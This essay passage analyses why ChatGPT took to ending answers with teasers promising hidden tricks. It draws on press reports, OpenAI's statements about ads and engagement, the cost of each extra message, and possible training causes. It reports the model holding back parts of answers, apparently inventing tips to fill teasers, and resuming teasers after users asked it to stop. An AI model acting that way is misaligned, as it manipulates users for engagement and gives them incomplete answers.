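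The saving disappears when the extra material is a single tip. If the tip takes three seconds to read, including it wastes 2.7 seconds on average. A teaser takes about as long to read as the tip itself, and users who want the tip still have to ask for it, so a teaser wastes four seconds on average. If half of the users want the tip, including it wastes 1.5 seconds and a teaser wastes eight. A chatbot designed to save users' time would therefore offer long additions and include short ones without asking.

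By this test, many of the endings in the press reports were poor choices even if ChatGPT had something worthwhile to add:

| Question or topic | What ChatGPT held out | Relation to the question |
|---|---|---|
| What a heart valve replacement is | The patient's experience, the risks, survival rates, and celebrities who have had one | The question was already answered, though a patient might need the risks |
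| A chicken stew recipe and how long it keeps | A cooks' trick to make it last a day longer | Adds to the storage advice the user had asked for |
| Choosing a car | Three cars "even better" for the user's needs | Implies that the recommendations already given were second best |
| Acoustic ceilings | A common mistake that makes them useless at 100 Hz | A warning that a buyer or installer would need |

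The first example comes from TechRadar, whose writer thought the original answer was perfect and was then tempted by the celebrities, including Mick Jagger. The stew example is from Večernji list's *Hrvat otkrio neobičnu promjenu na ChatGPT-u*, and the last two are from elDiarioAR, which quotes only the endings of the answers.

The answers about the car and the ceiling seem the most likely to have been partial. If ChatGPT could have named three better cars, it should have recommended them first. But the teaser might have been false. elDiarioAR quotes a Reddit user who edited and resent the same message to find out what the "one trick" was, and got a different trick each time. Another user it quotes noticed that in long conversations the promised secret had often already come up.

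These accounts suggest that ChatGPT often wrote the teaser without having a particular fact to offer. A language model generates its reply piece by piece, so it can advertise a trick before it has selected one. Getting a different trick on each retry doesn't prove this, since there are many ways to improve a stew and the model may produce a different real one each time. If there was no trick worth knowing, the first answer left nothing out, and the harm was a wasted message or an invented tip. Users can't tell whether a teaser has something useful behind it until they accept the offer.

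Accepting a teaser can also lead to another one. When the Croatian user asked for the storage trick, ChatGPT also offered "one thing" many people don't know that makes the stew much tastier. If every reply ends with a teaser and the user accepts each with probability a, one question produces an average of 1/(1 − a) replies. That is 1.25 replies if the user accepts one teaser in five, and 2.5 if the user accepts three in five. A continuation label with K = 1 would reward every teaser except the last one, which the user ignored.

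### Switching the suggestions off

TechRadar found a "Follow-up suggestions" switch in the settings of ChatGPT's mobile app, but none on the web. For web users, it recommended adding a custom instruction, which applies to every conversation, telling ChatGPT to end its response once it had given the main information. This made the suggestions less frequent but didn't eliminate them. Večernji list reports that a similar instruction solved the problem. A user in elDiarioAR's article asked ChatGPT to stop during a conversation and received an effusive apology, but the teasers soon returned.

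The habit persists even when users directly ask the model to stop, so training probably instilled it strongly, and OpenAI's instructions to the model may also have encouraged it. A setting helps only users who look for it, and those who don't suspect that anything is missing have no reason to look.

OpenAI continued to adjust the endings. On 5 May 2026 it introduced GPT-5.5 Instant, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported would replace GPT-5.3 as the model for all users. OpenAI claims in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* that the model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". That could refer to clarifying questions as well as closing offers, and many of the March teasers were statements rather than questions. OpenAI gives no count in either announcement. A model could also drop the phrases OpenAI listed in March and still leave the best car out of its answer. That would be worse for the user, who would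 no longer get a hint that there was more to ask for.

Some newer features reduce the need for another message, and others encourage one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6, introduced in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, can start answering while it is still working and add later findings "without another prompt". Two days later OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding tool, that suggests the user's next message. The suggestion appears in the message box, where the user can accept it with the Tab key, edit it, and choose whether to send it. The feature is on by default for subscribers in the test. Because the suggestion is outside the reply, it can't replace part of the answer, but it also makes continuing easier than stopping to consider whether the job is done.

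### What OpenAI says it optimizes

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success and wrote that it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". A teaser that delays the useful part of an answer works against resolving the user's problem. OpenAI also tracks whether users return, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and it expects people ChatGPT helps to want more from it and to subscribe.

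OpenAI does not explain in the post how it checks whether people have done what they came for. Return visits are easier to count, so OpenAI could end up using them to choose between versions, as Slingshot did, even if the stated goal is resolution.

OpenAI announced plans to test ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026. The principles quoted in Reece's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT* (2026) include that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers, and that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." According to elDiarioAR, OpenAI also says that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

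Taken literally, the pledge about time covers only one session-length metric. A company could keep the pledge and still train on whether the user sends another message, or choose the version with the most messages per user. OpenAI may well have meant the pledge more broadly, since the August post also rejects clicks as a measure of success. An outside auditor could more easily check a pledge that named message counts and continuation labels.

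Reece doubts that the principle can last, because a company that earns money from ads will find it hard not to optimize for more of them. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) also calls the pledge on time spent the hardest of OpenAI's promises to keep, and cites Meta, which gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising. Both were making predictions and had no evidence that OpenAI had already changed how it trained ChatGPT.

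### What an extra message is worth

An extra message only adds to OpenAI's costs under a flat subscription, but with ads it can pay for itself:

profit from an extra message = share of messages with an ad × income per ad − computing cost

If computing costs half a cent per message (an invented figure) and one message in ten carries an ad, OpenAI breaks even on an extra message when each ad earns five cents. It makes 0.3 cents per message if each ad earns eight cents, and loses 0.2 cents if each ad earns three. At three cents, even a company funded by ads would lose money on a user who kept chatting.

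Suppose teasers lead someone who sends 300 messages a month to send 60 more. The table shows the direct effect on profit, not counting cancellations or sign-ups caused by the teasers.

| How the user pays | Monthly effect of 60 extra messages |
|---|---|
| $20 subscription without ads | −$0.30 |
| Free, ads earn 3 cents each | −$0.12 |
| Free, ads earn 8 cents each | +$0.18 |

These amounts are small compared with the value of keeping or losing a subscriber. If teasers persuaded two more of every hundred subscribers to renew for another month at $20, the added fees would average 40 cents per subscriber, more than the 30 cents spent on computing. If teasers annoyed two in a hundred into leaving, OpenAI would lose their fees and still have paid for the computing. Under a subscription, then, OpenAI earns nothing from the extra message itself but still gains from anything that makes people keep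 paying.

Usage limits add another incentive. Free users can send only so many messages before they have to wait or pay, and asking for what a teaser promises uses up one of those messages. Teasers could therefore lead some people to subscribe sooner, but they could also drive others to a competitor. Večernji list reports that more users were talking about switching to Claude or Gemini.

Willison (2026) notes in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that OpenAI planned to test ads in the United States on the free version and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month there, while keeping the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans free of ads. GPT-5.3 Instant went to users on all plans and to developers, who pay for the amount of text they process. The teasers therefore came from a model used both by people who saw ads and by people who didn't. That counts against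 some Reddit users' theory that the endings were a space reserved for ads, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained one model for everybody with its advertising income in mind.

OpenAI needed the money. In its March article, elDiarioAR put the company's computing commitments at more than $1.3 trillion through 2033 and its annual revenue at no more than $25 billion. The article places ChatGPT in the second stage of what the writer Cory Doctorow calls "enshittification", in which a platform that once served its users well starts to exploit them for the benefit of its business customers. The pattern gives a reason for suspicion, but ChatGPT fits it only if the teasers served advertisers, and the article's evidence for that is limited to their timing and users' suspicions. OpenAI did not answer elDiarioAR's questions about the new endings.

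### Engagement signals and the choice of ads

OpenAI could use engagement data for advertising without training ChatGPT to prolong conversations. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported on 26 March that users rarely dismissed ads and that the ads were becoming more relevant "as we learn from feedback". Learning from how people respond to ads is different from learning which reply endings make them write again.

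Večernji list also claims that OpenAI updated its privacy policy to confirm that "engagement signals", including users' replies to teasers, would help personalize ads for free users. The newspaper quotes only the words "engagement signals", so the claim about teasers is too thinly supported to rely on. OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers wouldn't prevent such personalization, because OpenAI could use the signals itself without sharing them.

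If the claim were true, a teaser could be valuable even when the extra message cost more than its ads brought in. Someone who asks to hear about the New York condo deduction is probably interested in New York property, and even ignoring the offer reveals a little about the user.

In the March update OpenAI also reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the ads. This doesn't show whether the teasers affected trust. If OpenAI compared people who saw ads with people who didn't, both groups were getting the same kinds of endings, and any annoyance about them would have affected both.

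### Four possible causes

The people who compare replies for OpenAI may have liked the offers. A rater who sees "I can also tell you the mistake most installers make" may give the reply credit for the extra information it promises, and doesn't have to send another message to check that information. OpenAI has released updates based on such general preferences, including a version of GPT-4o in August 2024 that experiments and feedback indicated users tended to prefer. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet say in detail how that version's replies differed. A version that habitually ends replies with teasers could be released this way without anyone deciding that it should use them.

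Some evidence from older training data counts against this explanation. In the preference dataset that Shaikh and colleagues examined, the preferred replies contained fewer questions than the rejected ones. However, that dataset was synthetic, and a rater who would be irritated by a question may like a teaser phrased as a statement.

A second possible cause is the effort to avoid "dead ends", which OpenAI named as a goal of GPT-5.3 Instant. The launch post uses the phrase mainly for unnecessary refusals, though it also sounds like a wish to keep conversations going, and OpenAI wrote of things that "interrupt the flow of conversation". In the archery example, GPT-5.2 refused to help with aiming at a real target and offered several safer alternatives. A model trained to offer alternatives whenever it refuses might learn to add offers even when it hasn't refused. This is plausible, but GPT-5.3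 was supposed to refuse less often, so it should have needed fewer alternatives.

GPT-5.3 may also have got the habit of closing with offers from earlier models. Developers often train a new model partly on replies from an older one, as Meta did for its characters, and OpenAI's own examples show GPT-5.2 ending with "If you want, I can also". This would explain why GPT-5.3 made offers, but not why users noticed a sudden turn toward secrets and tricks. Something else would have had to strengthen the habit, such as the raters' preferences or a larger share of clickbait headlines in the training text.

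The last possible explanation is that OpenAI used an engagement target, either by training on whether users continued the conversation or by comparing versions on messages sent or return visits. Such a target could be expected to produce these endings, because they resemble the hint that kept people talking to Jessie. Meta has trained on a signal of this kind, p(continue). OpenAI also changes ChatGPT based on live experiments. In January 2026 it reduced its reasoning models' thinking time because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It doesn't say whether it observed this in ratings, messages sent or return visits.

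The quick correction is weaker evidence against an engagement target than it appears, because companies with different motives would have removed the teasers once they understood the complaints. A company might have done so only to help users, because it tracked return visits and saw annoyed users staying away, or because it feared for its reputation while introducing ads. The correction does make it unlikely that OpenAI was maximizing the number of messages regardless of what users thought.

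The older kind of offer also predates the January 2026 announcement of ads, so the ad tests can't have started the practice. On the public evidence, preference training combined with imitation explains the endings at least as well as a deliberate engagement target does, without assuming that anyone at OpenAI broke the company's stated principles. The explanations could both be true, since raters' preference for teasers and a rise in messages during an A/B test would both have favored the same version.

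### The records that would decide it

OpenAI could test these explanations with data it probably already has. The most direct test would be to take several thousand replies, add a teaser to those without one and remove it from the rest, and score both versions of each reply with every reward model used for GPT-5.3 Instant. The two versions would differ only in the teaser, so higher scores for the versions with teasers would show which signal had rewarded them.

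| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Raters liked offers | The reward model trained on raters' choices scores replies higher with a teaser |
| Avoiding dead ends | Teasers become more common during the training meant to reduce refusals |
| Imitation | Teasers are already common after the model has learned from older replies, before any reward is applied |
| Engagement target | A signal based on further messages or return visits scores teasers higher, or such a measure decided the release |

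OpenAI may have trained a single reward model on both raters' choices and users' behavior. To separate their effects, it would then have to retrain the model without one kind of data and compare the scores.

If OpenAI ran an A/B test for the 16 March update, the results would be just as informative about what the company values. Removing teasers should have reduced messages per session. If OpenAI saw that drop, found no gain in return visits and released the update anyway, it gave up engagement for the sake of its users, as its principles require. If return visits rose, the decision would fit its principles and its commercial interest equally well.

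To find out whether the teasers left problems unsolved, which none of these records would show, OpenAI would need to sample practical questions from early March, compare the first answer with what ChatGPT added after the user accepted the teaser, and have experts judge whether the addition was correct and belonged in the first answer. It could then count how many users who ignored the teaser asked about the same problem again within a week. Outsiders could do the first part with conversations that users donate. With a random sample of 400 donated conversations in which the user asked a practical question and accepted the teaser, they could estimate the share of incomplete first answers to within about five percentage points.
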